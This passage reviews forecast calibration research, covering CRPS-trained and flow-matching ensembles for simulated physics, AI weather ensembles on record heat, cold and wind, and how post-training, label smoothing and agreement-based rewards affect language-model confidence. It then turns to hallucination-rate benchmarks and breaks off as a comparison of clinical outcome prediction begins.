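Some of the undercoverage comes from the size of the ensembles, which had ten members in these tests. In a perfect ensemble, the true value behaves like one more draw, so it is equally likely to have any of 11 ranks and falls outside the members' range 2/11 of the time. That range therefore contains the true value only 82% of the time, too little for a 90% interval. This limit affects both designs equally, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

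Compression explains more of the difference in coverage. When Greenbury and colleagues trained flow matching on the original grid, its coverage became comparable to that of the CRPS-trained ensemble. Compressing the smoke data by a factor of 24 instead of 6 made both coverage and accuracy worse. CRPS-trained ensembles lost little coverage in the same compressed space on three of the systems, though on the quantum fluid the ensemble collapsed and produced no usable result. The problem seems to lie in combining flow matching with compression, rather than in compression alone.

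The comparison also favoured the CRPS-trained ensemble in how each model's version was chosen. Greenbury and colleagues kept the version of the ensemble with the best score for intervals, but used the final version of the flow-matching model, for which stopping early had not helped. They selected the ensemble this way because in some runs its intervals got worse late in training while its loss on held-out data kept falling. This can happen because the CRPS, like the Brier score, mixes calibration with accuracy. Choosing the ensemble's version by its loss instead would have made little difference on most systems, but would have given worse coverage on the quantum fluid, where the gap between the designs was large.

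Both designs' error margins became much too narrow when the models forecast further ahead using their own predictions as input. After 100 steps of the smoke simulation, the 90% intervals contained the true value 37% of the time for the CRPS-trained ensemble and 19% of the time for flow matching.

Greenbury and colleagues corrected most of this with conformal prediction. Using about 100 additional simulations for each system, they raised the average coverage of 90% intervals to between 90% and 92% on every system except the reacting chemicals, where the intervals covered too much of the test set. The correction made the typical smoke interval 2.9 times as wide for the CRPS-trained ensemble and 6.7 times as wide for flow matching. For the chemicals, the guarantee again held only on average. On a separate set of simulations, the CRPS-trained ensemble's corrected intervals covered 100% of the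 values for one kind of pattern but only 69% for another.

A model trained on squared error can also give error margins if developers make its forecasts random. Greenbury and colleagues trained one with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network, and kept dropout on when making forecasts. Its coverage error was 0.04 on the quantum fluid and 0.06 on the chemicals, as good as or better than the two main designs, but its forecasts of the chemicals had errors about ten times as large. All three losses could therefore give good coverage, but they differed in accuracy and in the computation they required.

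In these simulations, the starting state almost completely determines the future, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the model's own errors. Weather forecasts have another source of uncertainty, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly and small measurement errors grow.

### Storms over the United States

Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Data-Driven Regional Weather Forecasting*, made a similar comparison with real weather. Their diffusion model, HRRRCast, forecasts weather over the United States on a 3-kilometre grid. They compared its ten-member ensembles with those of a separate model they trained on CRPS.

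The diffusion ensemble had too little spread for many variables, while the CRPS-trained ensemble had a ratio closer to 1 for most of them. Both had too little spread for precipitation and for radar reflectivity, which indicates storm intensity. The test was less closely matched than the one on simulated systems. But HRRRCast works directly on the weather grid, so compression is unlikely to be the only reason diffusion ensembles can be too narrow.

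Carpenter and colleagues nevertheless kept diffusion for their main model because it produces sharper and more coherent storms. A forecaster who needs the probability of rain at one airport may prefer the CRPS-trained ensemble, while one who needs to know what a line of thunderstorms will look like may accept the diffusion model's narrower error margins.

Physics-based ensembles can also have poor error margins. In forecasts of three-hour rainfall in the summer and autumn of 2026, HRRRCast's spread was far smaller than its error, while the spread of HREF, an ensemble of physics-based models used by US forecasters, was larger than its error. HREF's probabilities were better calibrated for light and moderate rain, although HRRRCast had slightly better Brier scores for moderate rain at most forecast ranges. Both ensembles were overconfident about the heaviest rain, at least 25.4 mm in three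 hours, and HREF was more overconfident than HRRRCast. When HREF gave its highest probabilities, that much rain fell about 16% of the time, compared with 39% for HRRRCast.

### Can AI forecast a record?

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations of motion that apply equally to ordinary and unprecedented conditions. AI models learn from past weather, so critics have suggested they will fail when a heatwave exceeds anything on record.

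The most extensive evidence for this comes from a 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues, which Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. Zhang's group collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the weather at a grid point broke the record set there during the AI models' training period. In 2020 there were 162,751 such cases of heat over land, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. The group compared three AI models that each output a single forecast, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

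When all cases were counted, the AI models did better in most comparisons, but HRES did better on all three kinds of records at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew as records were broken by larger margins. Zhang's group concluded that AI models have limited ability to extrapolate beyond their training data.

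Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*; Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). Both point out that the three AI models were trained to predict averages, and that even an ideal forecast of the average looks bad when researchers examine only the days that turned out to be extreme.

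### Why an ideal forecast falls short of extremes

Let Y be how far a day's temperature departs from normal, and split it into two parts:

Y = S + N

The signal, S, is the part an ideal forecaster could predict from the available information, and the noise, N, is the part no one could predict. S and N are independent and each averages zero, so the ideal average forecast is S.

Suppose that signal and noise follow normal distributions with equal variance. On a day that turns out to be 10°C above normal, S and N must add up to 10. Since they have the same distribution, neither is expected to contribute more than the other, so each averages 5. In general,

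E[S | Y = y] = y × Var(S) / [Var(S) + Var(N)]

With equal variances, the ideal forecast averages half of any observed extreme. It falls short by an average of 3°C on days that are 6°C above normal, and by 6°C on days that are 12°C above. Zhang's group took this pattern, in which the shortfall grows with the size of the extreme, as evidence of a failure to extrapolate. But the forecast has no bias that anyone could correct in advance, because when it predicts 5°C above normal, the outcome averages 5°C above normal.

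The effect is weaker at short range, where more of the weather is predictable. If the signal has nine times the variance of the noise, the ideal forecast averages 90% of an observed extreme. Van Velthoven and colleagues give a proof that does not depend on normal distributions. They show that, for any forecast situation, an ideal average forecast falls below the mean of the outcomes that exceed a threshold, and raising the threshold cannot reduce the shortfall.

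An average also predicts too few records. In the example with equal variances, suppose a record requires a departure of three standard deviations. The temperature exceeds that level about once in 740 days, but the ideal average forecast exceeds it about 120 times less often because it varies less than the temperature.

Wessel and colleagues argue that this makes HRES an unfair comparison, since it simulates one possible future and does not shrink towards an average. That explains why HRES predicts more records, but it does not fully explain why HRES has smaller errors when a record occurs. If each HRES forecast were a random possible future, it would equal S + N′, where N′ is new noise unrelated to what happened. On days 10°C above normal, N′ would still average zero, so the HRES forecasts would also average 5°C above normal, and the extra noise would give them a larger squared error than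 the ideal average.

HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of Wessel and colleagues' record cases. A random draw from that ensemble would be above its average only about half the time, so the two must differ systematically, perhaps because HRES has finer resolution or because the ensemble tends to be too cool. Because of the selection effect, underpredicted records are weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate, but that effect alone does not explain why HRES did better than the AI models.

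### Testing ensembles on records

Ensembles allow a better test because they can give a record a realistic probability even when their average forecast is below it. Researchers can then score that probability on all days, including days when no record was set, so that false alarms also count.

Wessel and colleagues tested how well two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. WeatherGen is a version of GenCast for operational use, and WeatherNext 2 was trained with CRPS. The researchers compared both with the physics-based ECMWF ensemble, in its raw form and after a standard statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

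| Heat records | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen | Corrected physics-based ensemble | Raw physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in Brier score, three days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | Baseline |
| Records hotter than every member | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |
| Observed records ÷ forecast records, three days ahead | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 1.48 |

The temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble had predicted 36 hours earlier, while both AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

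The share of heat records that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast is a less trustworthy measure than the Brier score because it includes only days when a record occurred. An ensemble could lower this share by predicting extreme heat every day. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles, but it also predicted about 40% more records than occurred.

The diffusion model and the CRPS-trained model were both well calibrated for records. A diffusion ensemble can therefore have good error margins on real weather, even though HRRRCast's were too narrow.

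Van Velthoven and colleagues included cold and wind, and forecasts up to ten days ahead. They also tested forecasts of weather in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021 and a coarser grid. Their four AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2 again, U-Cast (also CRPS-trained), ArchesWeatherGen (a flow-matching model), and GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast).

The forecasts were scored with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record. For heat, the calculation replaces every forecast or observed temperature below the record with the record, then applies the usual formula. Suppose the record is 40°C and four members predict 38, 39, 41 and 42°C. If the day reaches only 37°C, applying the formula to the replaced values gives a penalty of 0.31°C, because two members predicted a record that did not happen.

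For forecasts two days ahead, this score at the record threshold was 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. For forecasts ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% better for heat and 9% to 17% better for cold.

The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse for winds at least two standard deviations beyond the record. This standard deviation measures how much the highest wind in a given month varies from year to year at the same place. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the ensemble for wind at every range and threshold tested.

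### False alarms and real records

For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage seemed to grow as the threshold moved further beyond the record. In forecasts made two days ahead, they were 55% to 62% better for temperatures at least two standard deviations above the record. But only 28 cases reached that level, and some probably belonged to the same heatwaves. Most of the advantage came from days when no such record occurred. In total, the physics-based ensemble gave these extremes about 8.3 times as much probability as their frequency justified.

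Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in forecasting heat two days ahead came from cases where no record was set. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model predicts record heat more accurately. There is better evidence of improved accuracy for record cold, because all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble on the cold extremes that occurred, even two standard deviations beyond the record.

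The training method did not determine the direction of the errors. WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen gave the most extreme heat about two-thirds of the probability it should have had, while U-Cast and GenCast-mini gave it more than twice as much as they should have. Each pair contains one CRPS-trained model and one that uses diffusion or flow matching. The models also differ in resolution, training period and starting data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

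### The winner depends on what counts as the truth

Researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model, because no instrument measures the temperature at every point on a global grid. ERA5, the reconstruction that most AI weather models are trained on, was made with one fixed version of ECMWF's model. The HRES analysis, from which HRES starts its forecasts, comes from a newer model with finer resolution.

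ERA5 and the HRES analysis often differ on extremes. In Wessel and colleagues' test year, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat and the HRES analysis contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, changing only the dataset used to measure the errors. The table gives root-mean-square errors two days ahead for the same forecasts and the same records, which they selected with ERA5:

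| Model | Heat records, error against ERA5 | Heat records, error against HRES analysis | Wind records, error against ERA5 | Wind records, error against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

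In heat forecasts, every AI model outperformed HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES outperformed them all when the reference was its own analysis. The main comparison by Zhang's group scored HRES against the HRES analysis and the AI models against ERA5. The group's finding also held for versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to the HRES analysis, but that dataset is the most favourable to HRES.

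The choice of dataset does not fully explain HRES's smaller errors on records. When each model was judged against its own dataset, the temperature error over all cases was almost the same for HRES (0.96°C) and GraphCast (0.98°C). On heat records, which were also identified separately in each dataset, the error rose to 1.16°C for HRES and 1.42°C for GraphCast. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records whichever dataset was used as ground truth. When HRES and an AI model both predicted a wind record, however, the AI model had the smaller error against ERA5.

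The choice of reference data also affects comparisons between ensembles. For their main results, Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against the HRES analysis, to which developers had adapted both AI ensembles. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles still had better Brier scores for record heat three and a half days ahead, but the physics-based ensemble did better at three days. By contrast, an earlier GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble in 2020 when scored against ERA5, but did worst against the HRES analysis.

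Van Velthoven and colleagues' main results used ERA5. When they switched to the HRES analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage for heat near the record threshold, though they mostly regained it for more extreme heat. WeatherNext 2, which its developers had adapted to the HRES analysis, did well when evaluated against that analysis.

Weather stations offer a more independent test, although both reconstructions also use station data. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 stations, using each station's own records. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains are the strongest evidence that the advantage for heat does not depend only on the choice of dataset. But about half of the station records were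 hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

### Local records and unfamiliar weather

Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles and still judge physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking weather. Their review did not include preprints, so it left out the two October studies, and almost all the tests of records it covered used AI models that output a single forecast. They also found that AI models predict the paths of tropical cyclones well but tend to underestimate the storms' intensity, which fits the weaker results for wind.

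An AI model that beats physics-based ensembles on local records may still be unable to forecast conditions unlike any in its training data. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be common in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. Messori and colleagues give the example of the 2024 rainstorm in Dubai, where rainfall was roughly twice the highest in the region's training data. GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. But FourCastNet, a different model, struggled to predict storms of the highest category when researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from its training data.

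## Measurements of language models: calibration before and after post-training

One way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and compute the share of answers that agree, much as forecasters use the spread of a weather ensemble's repeated runs to measure uncertainty. Researchers also use two other measures, and the three can differ widely for the same answer.

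### Three places to read a confidence

The most direct measure of a language model's confidence is the probability of the next token. When a question offers options A to D, the probabilities of the four letters as the next token, rescaled to add up to one, are a forecast like a classifier's. For labels with several tokens, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined", *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) arranges the labels in a tree of tokens and multiplies the probabilities along every branch. If "card" has a probability of 0.9 and "arrived" then has a probability of 0.8, the label "card_arrived" has a probability of 0.72.

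This works only when the possible answers can be listed. For open-ended questions, researchers can use semantic confidence, the share of sampled answers that have the most common meaning. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the most common answer is right. The third method is to ask the model to write its confidence as a percentage beside its answer.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia:

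| Answer | Times sampled |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 |
| "Sydney" | 2 |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 |
| "Melbourne" | 1 |

Six of the ten answers mean Canberra, so the semantic confidence is 60%. The next-token probability of "Canberra" is about 30%, because other correct answers begin with "It's" or "The". If asked for a percentage, the same model might write 95%.

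The confidence percentages that models state can also be unstable. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to state calibrated confidences. Responses that gave the same answer still came with different percentages. Even for one fixed answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several percentages.

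Agreement among samples is less arbitrary, but measuring it takes many samples. If a model gives a particular answer 60% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 50 samples, the standard deviation is about 7 points.

Calibration error also depends on which answer the confidence refers to. If the sampled answers to each of many questions have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each share equals the probability that its answer is right, then the most common answer is right 60% of the time. An answer picked at random from the samples is right only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Yu and colleagues measure the accuracy of individual answers and compute confidence as e^(−H), where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the shares. In the example, H is 0.90, which gives a confidence of 41%. Their calibration errors are therefore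 not directly comparable with errors based on the most common answer.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic calibration in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematical problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five examples in one of the three styles the model had to use: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer (chain of thought). They tested chain of thought only on the mathematical problems.

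They sampled 50 answers to each question, extracted most mathematical answers with simple text matching, and used a second language model to group the rest by meaning. They measured calibration error with a smoothed version of ECE that behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins five percentage points wide.

In more than 650 tests, nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, were well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies of next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions found that calibration can improve with model size, so the effect of size may depend on how researchers measure confidence.

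Calibration also varied less among base language models than among image classifiers, some of which are well calibrated and others severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers care more about accuracy and often continue as the held-out loss gets worse. If this is right, a predictive model can be less well calibrated than a generative one just because its developers trained it for too long.

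Models that are well calibrated on these four question sets may be miscalibrated on others. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if base models were miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On such questions, how often a claim appears in ordinary text is a poor guide to whether it is true.

### What post-training changes

Many of the post-trained models in the same tests were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The table shows calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on the competition-level problems:

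| Version and answer style | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, reasoning | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, reasoning | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The errors above 0.94 are somewhat suspect. An overconfident model's error cannot exceed one minus its accuracy, so an error of 0.947 means that the model almost always gave the same answer when a question was repeated and was right on at most about 5% of questions. Formatting may partly explain this. Nakkiran and colleagues excluded responses that were too long, and noticed that Qwen models in particular sometimes reasoned at length when told to reply in one word. The errors of about 0.5 for full-sentence answers are less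 extreme but still about 16 to 29 times those of the base models.

Post-training did not affect every model this much. On the same problems, errors across the three styles ranged from 0.017 to 0.138 for Mistral's post-trained Ministral-8B, and from 0.185 to 0.310 for the much larger Mistral Large.

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of a single model, Mistral-7B, which gives better evidence about the cause:

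1. The base model.
2. A version that developers then trained to imitate example responses to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning.
3. A version that they trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimize log loss, a proper scoring rule. DPO instead trains the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss for each pair keeps falling as this gap widens, and no term in it compares the model's confidence with how often such answers are true.

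A proper loss is not enough to keep a model calibrated if the training data differ from the questions people later ask. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They used ordinary log loss to fine-tune Mistral-7B on three collections of example responses. Its ECE on MMLU was 0.134 with Alpaca, 0.096 with Tulu3 and 0.071 with OpenHermes. The starting model, loss and exam were the same, so the choice of training data alone nearly halved the error.

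Huang and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, because fine-tuning minimizes loss on the example responses rather than on exam questions. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, which their theoretical bound links to worse calibration on new kinds of data.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning made the base versions of Qwen3 much less calibrated, with errors of 0.20 to 0.23, but they were underconfident. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem, and 30 reach the right number while the other 20 reach various wrong ones. Its semantic confidence is 60%. If most problems look like this, the most common answer is right almost every time, and the calibration error is close to 0.4. The 60% is too low for the most common answer, although it is the correct probability that any single solution is right.

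Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on the competition problems. Overconfidence is more dangerous for someone who uses agreement between answers to decide which ones to check, because wrong answers that all agree look safe.

Reasoning also makes next-token probabilities less useful for measuring uncertainty. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* found that the reasoning before a decision makes the probability of the decision token overconfident. Once a model has written "so the answer must be B", the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not the argument was sound. Measuring the uncertainty in the reasoning requires sampling the whole argument again.

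Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their conjecture that calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers from the question alone. They trained small additions to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each addition had to output, without any reasoning, the answers its model would eventually give to grade-school problems. Where an addition predicted these answers poorly, the model tended to be poorly calibrated. The test doesn't require the correct answers, so developers could use it to look for likely miscalibration on questions that have no answer key.

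### Training for lower confidence

Developers can repair some of the damage during fine-tuning. In ordinary training, the target is 100% for the token that actually came next. Label smoothing with a rate of 0.1 takes 10% of the target and spreads it equally over the whole vocabulary. If a token's true probability is q and the vocabulary has K tokens, the model now minimizes its expected loss by outputting

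0.9q + 0.1/K

A token that is certain to come next should therefore get only about 90%. Label smoothing biases a model towards lower confidence by design. It improves calibration only because fine-tuned models tend to be too confident, and it could make an already calibrated model underconfident.

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results on MMLU:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | ECE: ordinary loss | ECE: label smoothing | Accuracy: ordinary loss | Accuracy: label smoothing |
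|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu3 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.014 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Llama3-8B | Tulu3 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu3 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |

Across all three models, three fine-tuning collections and three exams, label smoothing never reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

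The benefit of label smoothing was smaller for Llama 3 models with 3 billion parameters than for those with 8 billion, and smaller again with 1 billion. Huang and colleagues proved that, other things being equal, a model with a large vocabulary and a small internal representation cannot concentrate its probability as sharply on one token. Such a model is less prone to overconfidence, so label smoothing has less to correct. Gemma2-2B is an exception, because it has only 2 billion parameters and a very large vocabulary but had by far the largest error in the table and the largest improvement. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its design, which caps the raw scores before converting them to probabilities.

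Label smoothing changes supervised fine-tuning, but the DPO results suggest that preference training needs a separate correction. *CATTO* (2026) adds calibration to preference training. Compared with DPO, it reduced ECE by 2.22% to 7.61% on familiar kinds of data and by 1.46% to 10.44% on unfamiliar kinds, while accuracy on five multiple-choice datasets stayed the same or rose slightly. Its advantage over the best-calibrated DPO variant was smaller, at 0.22% to 1.24% on familiar data.

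It may not always be possible to restore a model's calibration without losing some accuracy. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a post-trained model can or cannot be calibrated, with a critical accuracy threshold separating the two cases. In its experiments, further training on domain-specific knowledge greatly reduced overconfidence in wrong answers but slightly increased it in right ones.

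### Rewarding right answers for agreeing

A reward of one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one gives a model no reason to vary its wrong answers. If it repeats the same mistake every time, agreement will make the mistake look certain. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second reward, based on how each sampled answer compares with the others:

- A right answer earns the share of the other answers that agree with it.
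- A wrong answer earns the share that disagree with it.

In the Canberra example, each of the six right answers agrees with five of the other nine, so it gets 0.56 for agreement plus 1 for being right. Each Sydney answer disagrees with seven of the other nine and gets 0.78. The Melbourne answer disagrees with all nine and gets 1. If both rewards have equal weight, the totals are 1.56 for Canberra, 0.78 for Sydney and 1 for Melbourne. Training on these rewards favours Canberra most, but it also favours a mistake that appears only once over a mistake that several samples share.

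Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and tested them on HotpotQA and three other sets. Developers had already post-trained all three starting models, so these are not base models. The table gives averages over the four sets:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 41.6% | 0.173 | 0.747 |
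| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 44.9% | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both rewards | 43.0% | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 33.2% | 0.259 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 33.8% | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both rewards | 32.9% | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.9% | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 44.3% | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral-7B | Both rewards | 44.3% | 0.130 | 0.805 |

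The second reward lowered ECE by 35% to 57% compared with the starting models and also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It reduced average accuracy by at most two percentage points compared with the right-or-wrong reward alone. The right-or-wrong reward alone hardly changed average calibration, so it does not always noticeably worsen the calibration of an already post-trained model.

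The two rewards can conflict when a model rarely gets a question right. By the end of training, the second reward had a weight of 1.2. If one of eight sampled answers is right and the other seven are all different, the right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer earns 1.2. This conflict may help explain why Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 19% to only 27%, compared with 31% when the reward depended on correctness alone. When Yu and colleagues removed the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

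They also tested a method called RLCR, which adds a Brier score for the model's stated percentage to the right-or-wrong reward. For all three models, the percentages moved closer to the observed accuracy overall, with average ECE falling to between 0.163 and 0.199. They also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling to between 0.675 and 0.703. The comparison favours the agreement-based method because it used 16 sampled answers per question and RLCR used one.

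Sampling 16 answers also requires extra computation after training. Grouping them by meaning took 120 pairwise comparisons per question, each made by another language model. Yu and colleagues replaced this model with a simple measure of word overlap, and average ECE changed by at most 0.01. Discrimination got worse on questions answered in free-form sentences, probably because two sentences can mean the same thing but share few words.

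### Correcting the confidence afterwards

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and correct its probabilities. Dhar and colleagues did this for classification tasks where the prompt contains 20 or so labelled examples. Their calibrator, a network with only 0.61 million parameters, works as follows:

1. The language model predicts the label of each example in the prompt, seeing only the examples before it.
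2. The calibrator receives the probabilities of these predictions and information about whether they were right.
3. It estimates the chance that the language model's next prediction, for the new case, is right.
4. A program rescales the label probabilities so that the highest one equals this estimate.

Researchers trained the calibrator on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on new models and new tasks. Average expected calibration error fell from 12.2% to 4.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 18.3% to 6.1% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The rescaling is designed to change the model's confidence without changing which label ranks first, so it need not reduce accuracy. But it requires a fixed set of labels, examples with known answers and access to the model's token probabilities.

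### How often current models guess

Most people who use a chatbot see no probability at all, so it matters whether the model answers or admits that it does not know. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A later version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions and allows one attempt at each. The firm reports a "hallucination rate":

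hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

The rate is the share of questions a model guessed on, out of those it failed to answer correctly. In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported these rates for leading models:

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
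| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

All four are post-trained generative models, so neither label can explain why their rates range from 4% to 59%. Rates also change between versions from the same developer. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning* gives a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 percentage points in the next version. The rates for Gemini 4 are lower still, but the comparison is rough because the test changed.

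A low hallucination rate is not evidence of good calibration. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it answered 24 of the 40 questions it did not get right. If it attaches a confidence of 71% to every answer, it is almost perfectly calibrated, because 60 of its 84 answers are right. Model B gets 20 right, gets 4 wrong and declines 76, so its hallucination rate is 4/80, or 5%. If it attaches a confidence of 99% to every answer, it is overconfident by about 16 percentage points, because 20 of its 24 answers are right.

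The rate also omits the questions a model answered correctly, so it does not measure how much the model knows. A useless model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In Artificial Analysis's rankings from autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%, which means it declined 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

### Right once and right every time

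A model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

Very different patterns of error could produce such a drop. A model with a 97% chance of being right on every attempt at every question would be right five times in a row on 0.97⁵, or about 86%, of questions. Another model might always be right on 86% of the questions and right 79% of the time on the rest, which also gives about 97% on a single try. A user could avoid most of the second model's errors by learning which questions are difficult for it, but this would not help with the first model.

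The 97% and 86% figures count right answers without comparing them with a forecast, so they don't measure calibration. A model that stated 97% confidence in each answer could be perfectly calibrated on single tries and still fail the consistency test on one question in seven. A model could also be perfectly consistent but badly calibrated if it gave the same wrong answer every time with 99% confidence. To measure calibration with the same exam, researchers would need to record a confidence for each answer, such as the share of repeated tries that agree, and check whether answers with 90% agreement are right 90% of the time.

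## Head-to-head tests: predicting patient outcomes

Hospital records can be used to check predictions because they contain both what doctors knew about a patient at a given moment and what happened afterwards. Researchers have used them to compare language models with predictive models trained for the same task. Most of these tests use MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, public collections of anonymised records from one Boston hospital, so they are not fully independent of one another.

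### Prompted chatbots against trained trees

In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, with gradient-boosted trees. This predictive method adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The models predicted whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would leave hospital within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients in the MIMIC-IV dataset would move to intensive care within 24 hours.

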